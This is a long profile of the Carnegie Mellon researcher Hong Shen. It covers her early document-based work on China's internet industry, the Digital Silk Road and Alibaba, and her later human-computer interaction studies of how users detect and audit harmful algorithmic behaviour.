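# Hong Shen: from research on China's internet to the study of AI harms at Carnegie Mellon

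## Training, university posts and collaborators

Hong Shen studies the harms that AI systems do to people, and how those people can find, judge and reduce them. She works in the Human-Computer Interaction Institute, part of the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, although her doctorate is in communications and she first studied China's internet industry. In her best-known paper, *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), she, Alicia DeVos, Motahhare Eslami and Kenneth Holstein named the existing practice of software users noticing harmful behaviour in an algorithm during ordinary use and then looking into it.

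Several other researchers also publish as Hong Shen. The computer-science bibliography dblp numbers them and lists the Carnegie Mellon scholar as *Hong Shen 0004*. The others include a computer scientist at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou and a mobile-communications researcher at Southeast University in Nanjing. The Carnegie Mellon scholar is more likely to be confused with Hua Shen, who writes on human-AI alignment. According to NYU Shanghai's *Hua Shen* page, Hua Shen is an assistant professor of computer science with a doctorate from Pennsylvania State University, and also works across human-computer interaction and AI. A paper's subject does not always show which of the two wrote it, since Hong Shen co-wrote a 2024 study of "user-driven value alignment" in AI companions.

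### A doctorate in the political economy of communication

Shen received her PhD in 2017 from the Institute of Communications Research at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Her dissertation, *Across the Great (Fire) Wall*, covers three decades of China's dealings with the global internet and argues that Chinese firms and state agencies were pushing outward for much of that time. Dan Schiller, a historian of telecommunications, directed the research. John Nerone, a historian of the press, chaired the committee. Its other members were Anita Say Chan, Amanda Ciafone and Yuezhi Zhao, a leading political economist of Chinese media.

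The political economy of communication is the study of media and networks through ownership, investment, state policy and class. A political economist studying a newspaper asks who owns it, who buys the advertising, what the state permits and which groups gain from the arrangement, while other scholars might ask what it prints and how readers respond. The same questions can be asked about a cable network or a payment app, and in her dissertation Shen asks them about a whole industry. She divides it into equipment makers, network operators, providers of web services and applications, and the large companies and government bodies that use the networks, and she examines how the state and private capital interact in each part.

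Researchers in this field rely mostly on documents such as company accounts, regulatory filings, policy papers, trade statistics and the business press, which they read alongside earlier scholarship. They cannot rerun the 1990s with a different Chinese telecommunications policy, but they can support a claim by showing that records made by different parties for different purposes agree, or that an explanation for one branch of the industry also fits another. However, firms and ministries write down what suits them, and their records contain little about the network's users, who may appear in a filing only as a number of subscribers.

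### Posts at Carnegie Mellon

By 2018 Shen was publishing under a Carnegie Mellon affiliation. Her publisher's biography for *Alibaba Infrastructuring Global China* (2022), a short book on the Chinese internet company, gives her post as Systems Scientist at the Human-Computer Interaction Institute. It also lists two courses she taught there: Critical AI Studies for Public Policy, and a course on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in "sociotechnical systems", meaning systems in which the technology and the people around it have to be studied together.

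The order of her later titles is less clear. An undated profile at Seoul National University lists her as an Assistant Research Professor, while Microsoft Research's *AI & Society Fellows* page, which covers the 2024 fellows, lists her as an Assistant Professor. Carnegie Mellon appoints research and tenure-track faculty on separate tracks, so Shen may have changed track by then, or Microsoft may have shortened her title.

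She also advises doctoral students, including Qing Xiao, who belongs to the CARE (Collective AI Research and Evaluation) Lab at Carnegie Mellon, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Qing Xiao* page. Carnegie Mellon's *Publications* page for its joint research centre with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists Shen among the centre's faculty.

### Human-computer interaction and its evidence

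The institute's field, human-computer interaction (HCI), is the study of how people use computing systems and how those systems should be designed. Its researchers interview users, watch them work, run experiments on them, hold workshops with them, and build prototypes to see what happens when people try them. Readers generally expect an HCI study to end with some consequence for design, which sets the field apart from most social science.

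A later experiment by Shen's group illustrates the kind of evidence the field accepts. *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people's identity and experience affect how harmful they find a biased result. The researchers showed 2,197 people image search results, including some that earlier research had identified as biased against marginalised racial, gender or sexual-orientation groups, and asked for ratings. They then compared the ratings with the participants' demographics, experiences of discrimination, and social and technical knowledge.

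Participants from marginalised gender or sexual-orientation groups rated the examples differently from other people but, surprisingly, those from marginalised racial groups did not. Participants with friends or relatives in a marginalised group rated the examples differently from those without. Kingsley and colleagues also analysed qualitative data on why people saw the bias as they did.

The strengths and weaknesses here are nearly the opposite of the dissertation's. The researchers chose the examples, asked everyone the same kind of question and could count the answers, and another team could repeat the study. But a rating in an online experiment is only a rough guide to what the same person would do on meeting a biased result at work. Participants also cannot report what they cannot see, such as who paid for the search engine and what its owner wanted from it.

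Shen's first two papers in dblp, both from 2020, span her two fields. One is about how mobile payment in China has become infrastructure, a system on which other activity depends, so that a person without the app has trouble buying apples. The other is about how to redraw confusion matrices, the tables that sort an algorithm's right and wrong answers by type, so that the public can understand them. Because dblp indexes computer science, it leaves out most of her articles in communication journals. It therefore dates her entry into HCI but gives little indication of how much she had written before.

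### What an algorithm audit is

An algorithm audit tests whether an algorithmic system behaves in a biased or otherwise harmful way. The method is older than software. To find out whether landlords were turning away Black tenants, investigators would send pairs of applicants who matched in income, job and manner but differed in race, and compare the answers they got. If Black applicants fared worse across many landlords and many pairs, chance was an unlikely explanation.

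Auditors of software borrow this design. They change one characteristic of an input, hold the rest fixed and see whether the output changes. They don't need to read the program, which companies seldom let outsiders do. *Everyday algorithm auditing* cites an audit of race and gender discrimination in online housing markets and an investigation of whether gender affects a candidate's rank in résumé search engines.

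Sometimes an auditor cannot control the inputs and has to compare systems instead. In *Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear*, Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues collected ratings of 803 hotels from three online platforms. If one platform's scores for the same hotels consistently differ from the others in one direction, its way of calculating them may be the cause, although the platforms may also attract different guests. Eslami and colleagues concluded that one platform's rating algorithm did introduce a bias. They also asked how users discover such a bias and what they do once they know about it, a question close to the one Eslami later took up with Shen.

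Both kinds of audit have limits that matter for the rest of Shen's work. Auditors must decide beforehand what to vary or compare, so a team that never thinks to test how a system treats speakers of a certain dialect, for example, will not find a fault there, however careful its statistics. People must also judge whether a measured difference is a harm, and Kingsley and colleagues found that their judgments differ.

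### Collaborators, awards and a fellowship

Shen wrote her dissertation and her book alone, but almost all her HCI work is joint, in one case with ten other authors. Five Carnegie Mellon colleagues appear repeatedly in accounts of that work.

The first collaborator, Jason Hong, is a professor who works on HCI with an emphasis on privacy and security. He co-authored both of the 2020 papers. In 2021 he and Shen, with Haojian Jin and others, published a low-cost method for collecting users' privacy concerns about what a company does with their data. Hong is not an author of *Everyday algorithm auditing*, though its authors thank him for comments.

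Haiyi Zhu also began working with Shen in 2020, on the confusion-matrix paper. Zhu is an associate professor who directs the university's Social AI Group. On her site, she describes her research as the work of both an AI designer and a social scientist. She draws on social theory to design applications and studies how people behave around AI, including when they decline to use it. Her next project with Shen was *Value Cards*, a toolkit for teaching students about the social effects of machine learning, which they and four co-authors first posted in October 2020.

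Holstein and Eslami first appear as Shen's co-authors in 2021, on the everyday auditing paper. Holstein is an assistant professor in the same institute, where he directs the CoALA Lab. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Ken Holstein* page, he studies AI-augmented work and the design and evaluation of AI for real-world use. He particularly wants AI systems to respect workers' knowledge of their jobs. Eslami, also an assistant professor, already had auditing experience from the hotel study, which she did at the University of Illinois. Shen earned her doctorate at Illinois, but dblp lists no joint paper by the two until both were at Carnegie Mellon.

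Hoda Heidari, who works on the fairness and governance of AI, was the last of these collaborators to start working with Shen, in 2024. She also co-authored a 2025 report on what testers of generative AI could learn from cybersecurity. Her first paper with Shen, *AI Failure Cards*, is about AI in homeless services. It is part of a wider project on AI in social services that Shen and her collaborators launched in 2023. The contributors listed in the Block Center for Technology and Society's *CommunityAI* article on that project include Heidari, Holstein and Zhu, as well as Fei Fang of Carnegie Mellon and Nev Jones of the University of Pittsburgh.

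Up to October 2024, dblp lists fourteen journal and conference papers by Shen, excluding preprints. Hong, Zhu and Holstein each co-wrote five of them, Eslami co-wrote four, and Heidari co-wrote one. Students also did much of the work. Wesley Hanwen Deng, for instance, co-wrote *Value Cards* and was later the first author of a study of how companies involve users in audits.

Shen's position in author lists has also changed. In HCI, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author has often supervised it. Shen is the first author of both papers from 2020 and of *Everyday algorithm auditing*. She is the last of nine authors on *AI Failure Cards* in 2024, and also the last author on the rating experiment from that year. Author order is only a rough guide to who did what, but the change is consistent with her having begun to run projects through students.

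One of the joint papers, a study of what frontline workers and unhoused people thought of AI in homeless services, won a Best Paper Award in 2023 at CHI, the main conference in HCI. Tzu-Sheng Kuo was the first author and Shen the second, followed by Jisoo Geum, Jones, Hong, Zhu and Holstein.

The following year Shen became an AI & Society Fellow at Microsoft Research. Llorens (2024) said in *Research Forum Closing Remarks and Announcements* that January that Microsoft had issued the programme's first call for proposals the previous autumn. Shen's topic was the "human infrastructure" of AI red teaming, meaning the people who do this work and the arrangements under which they do it. Red teaming is organised testing in which people try to make an AI system fail in order to expose its faults. Deng, Holstein, Eslami and Hong held fellowships in the same year for a separate project on how to regulate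 AI, given the difficulties companies face in developing it responsibly.

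## Document studies of China's internet policy and companies

### The case against the "giant cage"

In the first chapter of her dissertation, Shen argues that scholars and journalists paid so much attention to censorship in China that they overlooked how far foreign money had helped to build the country's internet industry, and how actively that industry was expanding abroad. She opens the chapter with "China's internet: A giant cage", an April 2013 special report in *The Economist* that described a national network the Communist Party had fenced off from the rest of the world. Shen accepts that the state censors heavily, but argues that this picture is misleading.

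Her account runs from 1987, when China sent its first international email, to 2015. In the 1990s the government let foreign equipment makers into the Chinese market, hoping to acquire their technology, and foreign firms came to dominate that market. By the end of the decade they were so strong in mobile networks that the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE sought customers overseas, partly to avoid competing with the foreign firms at home. So Shen reads the "going out" policy, under which the state encouraged companies to invest abroad, as a sign of weakness as well as strength.

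The central idea of the dissertation comes from the geographer David Harvey, who distinguished a territorial logic of power from a capitalist one. A state wants control over a fixed territory, while a company wants profit and will cross borders to get it. The two logics often align. In 2006, for example, a Chinese state bank made a cheap loan of about $16.6 million for a wireless network in Sierra Leone, and Huawei won the work. But they can also conflict, sometimes inside a single agency. The agency that holds the state's shares in large companies has to make them profitable while keeping them in line with foreign policy. In Africa, some state firms pursued profit in ways that set off local protests and damaged China's diplomacy.

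This idea is hard to prove wrong because both cooperation and conflict fit it. It becomes more informative when Shen compares the branches of the industry, because the comparison produces claims that can be checked. She finds that the state-owned network operators mostly follow the government, which appoints their leaders. Equipment makers earn more abroad and sometimes keep their distance from the government. Web companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have the closest ties to foreign investors but depend on a home market that the state controls.

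### Overseas deals and political connections

To measure the expansion, Shen compiled the overseas deals of $100 million or more that Chinese internet companies attempted between 2005 and 2015. She started with an investment database that two Washington think tanks maintain and added information from the business press and annual reports. She counted 88 deals, including one in 2005 and 22 in 2015. Equipment makers attempted 55, web companies 22 and network operators 11. Ten of the 88 deals ran into trouble, eight of them attempted by equipment makers. Web companies had no deals of this size before 2010 but completed 16 in 2014 and 2015.

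The deals were spread widely: 34 in Asia, 22 in North America, 14 in Europe, 12 in Africa, five in Latin America and one in Australia. But a count of deals can overstate how international an industry is. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba still earned over 90% of their 2015 revenue in China. Among the operators, only China Mobile had a share of any foreign market, in Pakistan. The United States had largely shut Huawei out on security grounds. Shen's figures led her to much the same conclusion about the internet industry as the economist Peter Nolan, who had argued in a 2012 book that China was not buying the world.

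For her other dataset, she coded 190 mainland-based directors and senior managers at 20 large internet companies on four yes-or-no questions. She found that 118 (62%) sat on a board with directors from other transnational corporations and 61 (32%) had studied outside mainland China. She also found that 72 (38%) worked or had worked for a government body, and 82 (43%) had taken part in party-state organisations such as the people's congresses. Among the 20 company heads, 16 held or had held a party-state position, which is probably a minimum because such affiliations are not always public.

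Coding executives as either politically connected or not hides large differences between them. The head of China Unicom belonged to the party's Central Committee, one of the most powerful bodies in the country, while Jack Ma of Alibaba belonged to a provincial advisory body and a cultural-industry association, yet both count as connected. A researcher also can't tell from a committee seat whether the party was disciplining a businessman or the businessman was lobbying the party. To find out, Shen studied executives' speeches, interviews and policy proposals, and concluded that even executives with extensive foreign ties had to court the state for protection and access to the domestic market.

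A year before finishing her dissertation, Shen (2016), in *China and global internet governance*, applied similar reasoning to how the internet's international rules are made. Commentators usually explain China's position as "cyber-sovereignty", the view that governments should be in charge. She objects that this reduces China's policies to political control. The dissertation's chapter on the subject adds that while the Chinese government argued loudly for its position at a UN telecommunications conference in 2012, engineers from private Chinese firms were becoming prominent in the bodies that write technical standards. She therefore thought China and the United States might agree on some matters, such as leaving room for their own companies to operate across borders.

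### The Digital Silk Road

The Belt and Road Initiative is an infrastructure, trade and investment programme that Xi Jinping proposed in 2013. It covers more than 60 countries and has an estimated cost of $1 trillion. Most research on it concerned ports, railways and pipelines. Shen (2018) instead studied its cables, data centres and payment systems in *Building a Digital Silk Road?*

She calls her method a two-level document analysis. She first read trade journals, news reports and scholarship to establish the economic and political background, then found and read the primary documents, namely government policies and the proposals, speeches and interviews of officials and executives. The background reading supplies what official texts leave out. For instance, they tend to play down industrial overcapacity, but a trade source put the excess in China's optical fibre and cable industry at more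 than 50% by the end of 2015, which may help explain a government call to lay cable abroad.

Shen identifies five aims that the state gave its internet companies, and for each she names a difficulty.

| Aim | One of her examples | Difficulty she expects |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce industrial overcapacity | Two Chinese banks gave the Indian operator Bharti Airtel a $2.5 billion credit line, and Airtel bought equipment from Huawei and ZTE | A new building boom may add to the excess |
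| Help other Chinese companies go abroad | Alibaba Cloud's overseas data centres serve Chinese software firms | Chinese companies also fight each other, as Huawei and ZTE did in Europe |
| Spread the use of the renminbi | A Chinese system for clearing cross-border payments | China's own banks rely on American suppliers such as IBM |
| Build a network centred on China | Undersea and land cables, and the Beidou satellite system | Operators bear high costs and also answer to investors |
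| Promote an "inclusive globalization" through the internet | Alibaba's digital free-trade zone in Malaysia | China's protective internet laws sit badly with free trade |

Shen's account of the China–Pakistan fibre-optic cable uses published sources to connect the project's lender, supplier and strategic motive. The two countries launched the project in May 2016, with a $44 million loan on favourable terms from China's Export-Import Bank and equipment from Huawei, which gained a customer. Pakistan had only four undersea cables to the outside world, so a land route through China to Central Asia and Europe promised a better connection. China gained an alternative route to the global network that avoids the crowded Strait of Malacca.

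She had much less evidence about results. The article came out two years after the cable's launch, and she writes that many of the tensions she describes "remain speculative" at that early stage.

### Alibaba as a company and as infrastructure

Shen wrote a short book about Alibaba, which also appears in both the dissertation and the Silk Road article. *Alibaba: Infrastructuring Global China* came out in 2021 with a 2022 copyright date. Shen argues that Alibaba is a prominent example of China's expansion abroad and supplies the basic infrastructure for it. A Chinese manufacturer can find foreign buyers on Alibaba's trading sites, take payment through its financial services and run software in its data centres. The book examines the company's history and then its economic, political and cultural sides.

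The Gaidar Institute's publishing house released a Russian edition in 2026. *Maria Girich on a book by Hong Shen “Alibaba. Infrastructuring Global China”*, a review by one of the institute's researchers, discusses at length whether Alibaba is really a Chinese company. The dissertation had already found that SoftBank of Japan and Yahoo of the United States together held more than half of Alibaba's shares. They could do so through a variable interest entity, a complex corporate structure that lets foreigners invest in and profit from Chinese businesses in industries that the state restricts. Alibaba also benefited from protection. Girich gives the example of a licensing rule for online payments that only Chinese-owned firms could satisfy, which helped Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, against PayPal.

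She also reports that foreign sales brought in only about 10% of Alibaba's revenue, and that the company turned back towards the domestic market after seeing that demand there was much larger. This limits the book's thesis somewhat. A company can matter to other firms' exports while earning little abroad itself, but the ownership and revenue figures alone do not show how many exporters depended on Alibaba.

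### What the provinces did with the label

Company filings and policy papers are good evidence of who owns a firm, what a deal was worth and what a ministry said it wanted. They are weaker evidence of whether anyone built what was planned. A ministry can also rename a project that was already under way.

Oreglia and Zheng, in *The Digital Silk Road between National Rhetoric and Provincial Ambitions* (2024), examined the Silk Road idea in a much larger set of plans. They collected 31 documents from central bodies and 130 from provincial-level ones, covering 2015 to July 2022. The central government's interest was brief. It issued 21 of its 31 documents by 2019, and the 2015 plan that launched the idea devoted 56 of its 5,598 words to it in the English version. Provincial governments kept issuing documents, peaking at 42 in 2021, and used the label mostly to justify their own digital projects.

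Guangxi, a southern region with little technology industry, went furthest. In 2014 it and the national internet regulator proposed a "China–ASEAN Information Harbor" to link China with Southeast Asia, and the central government took up the idea. By 2021 Guangxi had built 11 backbone networks to other provinces and seven cross-border land cables. But the central government did not fund the project, and no Southeast Asian partner invested or did business there, as the regional government admitted. In Oreglia and Zheng's reading, Guangxi mainly wanted better infrastructure at home.

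Oreglia and Zheng find that Shen's overcapacity argument fits provinces with a large electronics industry, such as Guangdong and Jiangsu. Provinces without one have no surplus equipment to export and hope to use the Silk Road to acquire an industry. They also find little evidence that technology companies consult the policy when choosing their markets, which weakens Shen's picture of a growing alliance between the companies and the state. They describe a 2014 ministry plan for land cables to Pakistan and three Central Asian countries as essentially a repackaging of work that began in the late 1990s. These findings make it less clear that the Silk Road policy explains the loan and Huawei's contract for the Pakistan cable.

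Shen's more general warning against treating the Chinese state as a single actor holds up rather well here, and she had discussed tension between the centre and the provinces in her dissertation. But her five aims come largely from central policy and the statements of big companies, so they leave little room for the provinces. Oreglia and Zheng, who thank Shen for her feedback, also worked from documents and cannot guarantee that they found them all. They had the advantage of working later, and could compare some of the plans with their results because by 2022 officials had written reports complaining about what had gone wrong.

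### Mobile payments from the user's side

Users hardly appear in any of this work. After moving to Carnegie Mellon, Shen studied infrastructure from their perspective. In *‘I Can’t Even Buy Apples If I Don’t Use Mobile Pay?’*, Shen, Faklaris and colleagues (2020) studied Alipay and its rival WeChat Pay, which together held over 90% of the Chinese market. Following the information systems scholars Susan Leigh Star and Geoffrey Bowker, they defined infrastructure as a stable technical and social base on which other tools and activities rest. People tend to notice it only when it breaks down. In the Silk Road article, the word mostly meant cables and data centres, and in the Alibaba book it covers a commercial platform. The 2020 paper also uses it to describe a person's dependence on an app.

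In August 2018, the researchers ran an online survey of users in China. They received 639 completed responses and kept 466 after removing those from people who did not actively use the apps or did not answer attentively. The sample covered 26 provinces and ages from 18 to 69, but it leaned towards the young and urban, and 84% had at least a four-year degree. In 2019, the researchers interviewed 12 of these respondents by video.

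Respondents used the apps for far more than online shopping. In the previous month, 92% of Alipay users had paid with it in physical shops and 67% had paid utility bills. Among WeChat Pay users, 79% had sent or received digital "red packets", the gifts of money customary at weddings and holidays. Some couples sent each other 5.20 yuan on 20 May because the number sounds like "I love you" in Mandarin.

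To find out what mobile payments depended on, Shen and colleagues asked people to describe the last time a payment had failed. Some had no signal or a dead battery, and one man couldn't scan the code because he had scratched his camera lens. Others had tried to pay a shopkeeper who had no smartphone, or a supermarket that had signed an exclusive deal with the other app. The apples in the paper's title come from a 64-year-old man who had hesitated to use mobile payments until a vendor without change refused his cash.

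He comes about as close as anyone in the study to the people with the most to lose. The researchers recruited online and kept only active users, so they learned about non-users only second-hand. One passenger, for example, paid an elderly woman's fare after a bus driver insisted on Alipay or WeChat Pay. The researchers also didn't interview vendors or company staff. Still, the failures led them to question the common hope that mobile money will bring poor people into the financial system, because it can shut out anyone who lacks a phone, a bank card or the skill to use them. They suggest that governments keep cash as a mandatory alternative and consider an open payment standard so that users can switch between providers.

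## Studies of how users find harmful behaviour in algorithms

### The 2021 paper and its cases

In the mobile payment study, Shen learned what the apps depended on by asking people about times the apps had failed. *Everyday algorithm auditing*, published a year later, is about people who investigated the failures they met in ordinary use. The paper defines everyday auditing broadly, to include any way users detect, understand or question problematic behaviour in an algorithm through their day-to-day use of it. This covers a user who posts a single complaint as well as one who runs fifty tests.

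Shen, DeVos, Eslami and Holstein argue that such users can find faults that experts miss. Experts usually test a system away from the places where people use it, and they may lack the background to recognise a harm or know where to look. One product team spent months reducing gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software, but learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

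The researchers began with well-known cases that at least one of them already knew, then searched news and social media for more, ending up with 15. In one, Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as gorillas. In another, Google Translate turned Persian condolences into congratulations when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. YouTubers reported that the site was cutting off advertising revenue for videos with LGBTQ+ content. A technology entrepreneur found that his Apple Card had 20 times his wife's credit limit, although she had the higher credit score.

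The cases vary in expertise, collectiveness and organicness. Latanya Sweeney, who started her audit after a Google search for her own name brought up an advertisement about an arrest record, is a professor who studies government and technology, while most of the business owners who investigated the review site Yelp had no special knowledge of algorithms. Collectiveness is the degree to which users work together, which can be low even when many take part. Organicness is the degree to which an audit grows out of ordinary use without an outsider directing it. ImageNet Roulette, a website that showed people how an image-recognition system would label their photographs, began with the researchers and artists who built it, but became more organic as users chose their own pictures and compared the results.

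The paper examines four cases closely, all of them largely organic.

| Case | Users' expertise | How far they worked together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial bias in Twitter's image cropping | Many had technical skills, few knew about such algorithms | Closely, on Twitter itself | An official response and a change to cropping |
| Gender bias in Twitter's image cropping | Some were computer science researchers | Mostly alone | Very little |
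| Advertising bias on Yelp | Mostly none beyond using the site | Closely, on Yelp's forums | Wide publicity and failed lawsuits |
| Inflated scores on Booking.com | Mostly none beyond using the site | Mostly alone | Little publicity, but a later change to the scores |

### Twitter, Booking.com and Yelp

Shen and her co-authors divide an everyday audit into four phases: initiation, raising awareness, hypothesising and testing, and remediation. Users may move back and forth between phases or stop before the end. The Twitter case on racial bias went through all four.

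In September 2020, a PhD student named Colin Madland tweeted about Zoom's failure to recognise a Black colleague's face. His picture showed both men, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who is white. Twitter was using a neural network to crop each picture around the part that people were most likely to look at, and had tested it for bias before putting it into use. Madland also tweeted about the crop, which raised awareness of it. When he flipped the picture so that the two men changed sides, the preview still showed him.

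Other users then designed tests of their own. One put Barack Obama at one end of a long image and Mitch McConnell at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. To test whether McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one explained this, the user followed the logic of a formal audit and swapped the ties, but got the same result. People also varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs. An engineering team lead at Twitter joined in to explain that the cropping did not use facial recognition.

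Twitter apologised and promised to rely less on automatic cropping. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) report in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* that the company removed the algorithm altogether in May 2021 and later released the code for a "bias bounty", a competition to find further problems. A few photographs of famous people could not show how often the software favoured white faces, but the users' tests prompted Kyra Yee and colleagues to measure the differences between racial and gender groups statistically.

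The gender case involved the same algorithm. In January 2019, it cropped the heads off both women but neither man in a picture of four AI researchers. Few people joined that audit, although the person who started it had a following comparable to Madland's. The paper presents several possible explanations for the difference in participation, including the attention that Black Lives Matter drew to racial justice in 2020, but does not settle on one.

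On Booking.com, the site whose scores Eslami had audited in her hotel study, users could hardly communicate with one another. Guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question expected a score of 0 or 1 out of 10 and got 2.5. Many noticed this independently, and each had to try combinations of marks alone. They could warn others only in the text of a hotel review. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1, which the authors think was probably an indirect result of the complaints.

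Business owners on Yelp could talk to each other in the site's discussion forums. They suspected that Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising, and they compared what happened to their reviews after calls from its sales staff. Their case became far better known than the Booking.com one. (The paper mentions almost 700 lawsuits, but the article it cites is about nearly 700 complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, so there were probably far fewer lawsuits.) But the courts found no scientific evidence of the bias, whereas the Booking.com users were right. Talking to each other helps users spread a suspicion, but these two cases don't suggest that the best-known suspicions are the most accurate.

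The 15 cases also can't show how often everyday auditing works or provide a fair comparison between users and experts, though they do show that users sometimes catch what experts miss. Shen and her colleagues found the cases through the news, social media and their own memories, so someone had already noticed each harm and told enough other people about it. The sample could not include harms that nobody noticed and was unlikely to include complaints that a company quietly ignored. The researchers call their account of the phases a set of untested assumptions.

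### Counterpublics and everyday resistance

Shen and her co-authors use social and communication theory to explain what the users were doing. The philosopher Nancy Fraser developed the idea of counterpublics as a criticism of Jürgen Habermas's account of a single public sphere. She argued that members of disadvantaged groups also meet in separate arenas, where they discuss their situation and form their own view of it. The YouTubers are probably the clearest example of a counterpublic. They tested the site with new examples, checked each other's findings and organised on Twitter and on Patreon, where fans pay creators directly. Unlike a crowdworker whom a researcher hires to do a set task alone, they decided for themselves what to test next.

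The idea of everyday resistance comes from the work of Michel de Certeau and James Scott on how people oppose the powerful through small, incidental acts instead of organised revolt. Some Booking.com guests, for instance, adjusted their ratings until the algorithm produced the score they wanted. TikTok users who believed the app was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour watched and commented on those videos to get the app to promote them again. The paper calls this "collective repair".

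The theory fits some cases better than others. Thousands of Twitter users trying out photographs for a few days are not obviously a disadvantaged group, and a counterpublic can agree on something false. Still, the theory draws attention to who owns the place where users talk, a question close to those Shen asked in her dissertation. Critics of Yelp and Twitter organised on the platforms they were criticising. The paper warns that a company could suppress such discussions, and that some users may feel safer holding them elsewhere.

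### Follow-up studies of users and companies

Shen's group then looked more closely at how people search for bias. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people to think aloud while searching Google Images for pictures of, for example, a librarian, a thug and a wedding, and then to make up their own searches. All but one then took part in a 14-day diary study, submitting 160 reports of possible harm, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. Small groups discussed some of these reports in four workshops.

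Participants mostly relied on their own experience to decide where to look for bias. One plus-size participant noticed which body types were missing from pictures of groups, and later searched for "gamer" because of conversations with a partner who played video games. Participants also disagreed. One thought the results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while many others saw too little diversity in them. Some people expected a bias and concluded that it was there even though they found little or no evidence of it. Only 84 of the 160 reports gave any indication that an algorithm was involved.

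The researchers encouraged people to find something by telling them what to look for and paying $5 a report, up to $30. The study is therefore good evidence of what users can find when asked, but weaker evidence of what they would notice unprompted. Given the findings about race in Kingsley and colleagues' later rating experiment, published in 2024, a company also can't assume that personal experience will help members of the affected group see a problem that others miss.

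Li, Kingsley and colleagues studied larger groups, using 17,984 tweets about four cases: Twitter's image cropping, ImageNet Roulette, the Apple Card and Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as European paintings. They coded 1,800 tweets by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest into five roles. People proposed explanations (hypothesising), posted examples (evidence collection), passed on news and tagged others (amplification), supplied background (contextualisation) or reacted, often with swearing and jokes (escalation).

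Most people tweeted only once. In the Twitter cropping case, about 6% of the 10,160 participants tweeted more than once. The mix of roles varied by case. Escalation made up 69% of the tweets about Twitter's cropping, amplification 85% of those about the Apple Card and evidence 73% of those about Portrait AI. Hypothesising made up less than 6% of the tweets in every case. The researchers conclude that many brief, emotional tweets can matter because together they attract journalists, companies and regulators, although the data cannot prove that the tweets caused the responses.

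"Everyday Algorithm Auditing" calls three of its cases successful because an institution reacted. The Apple Card audit counts as a success because New York's financial regulator opened an investigation, even though it eventually found no illegal discrimination against women. Portrait AI is the exception. The app portrayed people of colour as white, and over a million people had installed the Android version. Most users who posted their portraits said little about bias, and among these studies, this case comes closest to showing how easily users can let a visible harm pass. The developer added an apology to the app's description but had not fixed the problem when the paper came out.

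Companies had meanwhile begun to recruit users for this work. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies. Eleven of them also helped design an audit report and two possible ways of running an audit. All 12 had already involved users in testing, so the study describes the practice among teams that had adopted it but can't show how common it is.

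The practitioners wanted to understand how harms felt to users and to find problems their own teams could not see. One team that was building a model to predict charitable donors talked to donors from minority backgrounds, realised that its database favoured privileged groups and changed how it framed the problem. Some practitioners also wanted quotations from unhappy users, because these persuaded managers better than graphs did. But they had trouble recruiting people with the relevant experience, and guiding them without passing on the team's own blind spots. Combining the results was also hard, because a majority vote may override the minority that the system harms.

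### Users and generative AI

These three studies are now dated in one important respect. Users of image search or Twitter could compare results in public, but a chatbot's answer depends on the conversation, which is usually private, and the user can argue with it. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied people whose AI companions, chatbots they treat as friends or partners, had made biased or discriminatory statements.

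The earlier auditors mostly detected and reported faults. The companion users also tried to correct them over repeated exchanges. They chose which statements to challenge and how, guided by their own values and those of their communities. Some chose not to change the technical settings because doing so would have disrupted their experience with the companion. This approach lets users try to fix a problem without waiting for the company, but correcting one companion does not by itself change the product for anyone else, and a private correction leaves no public evidence for others to build on.

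A survey from April 2026, reported in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, bears more directly on the 2021 claim that users are good at finding harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 people in the United States about 24 scenarios involving a fictional chatbot, two for each of 12 ways in which generative AI can fail. Each participant saw one scenario. About half read only what someone was using the chatbot for, such as finding a nut-free recipe for a guest with an allergy, and described something that might go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong. Eight experts had first checked that each scenario matched the failure it was meant to represent.

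Of the responses from people who had to imagine the failure, 27% mentioned made-up information and 28% mentioned output that was poor in some other way. These people rarely brought up malicious use or the way developers collect and use data, although both are common in published reports of AI incidents. The setting strongly affected which harms people thought of. They worried about false beliefs when a lapse in common sense happened in a trivia quiz, but about injury when the same lapse happened in a recipe.

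This narrows the 2021 claim considerably. Each of the 15 earlier cases involved a visible result or effect, such as a cropped photograph or a credit limit. Chatbot users can spot a wrong answer, but not whose writing or pictures the developer used to train the chatbot. More practice with it would not necessarily help them find out.

The survey may understate what people know, since a participant who knows how developers collect data might still think first of the AI giving a wrong answer when asked what could go wrong. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, which the researchers acknowledge may have discouraged thoughts of malicious use. In addition, 93% of the sample already used generative AI. Non-users raised data collection more often, and one called the technology "built on the theft of intellectual properties", so an audit that recruits only users would leave out people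 with such concerns.

### Evidence and the burden of collecting it

Even when users notice a harm, they may not be able to show how widespread it is. *Everyday algorithm auditing* distinguishes harms that a single example can establish from those that require comparison. One photograph labelled "gorillas" was enough to establish the harm, but Sweeney had to search for many names and compare the results statistically to show that Google displayed arrest advertisements more often for Black-sounding names. Few users have the time or training for that. In 2022, Michelle Lam and colleagues presented IndieLabel, a tool intended to reduce the effort. Deng and colleagues describe it as a way for users to flag possible biases and then write reports for the people who make decisions about the system.

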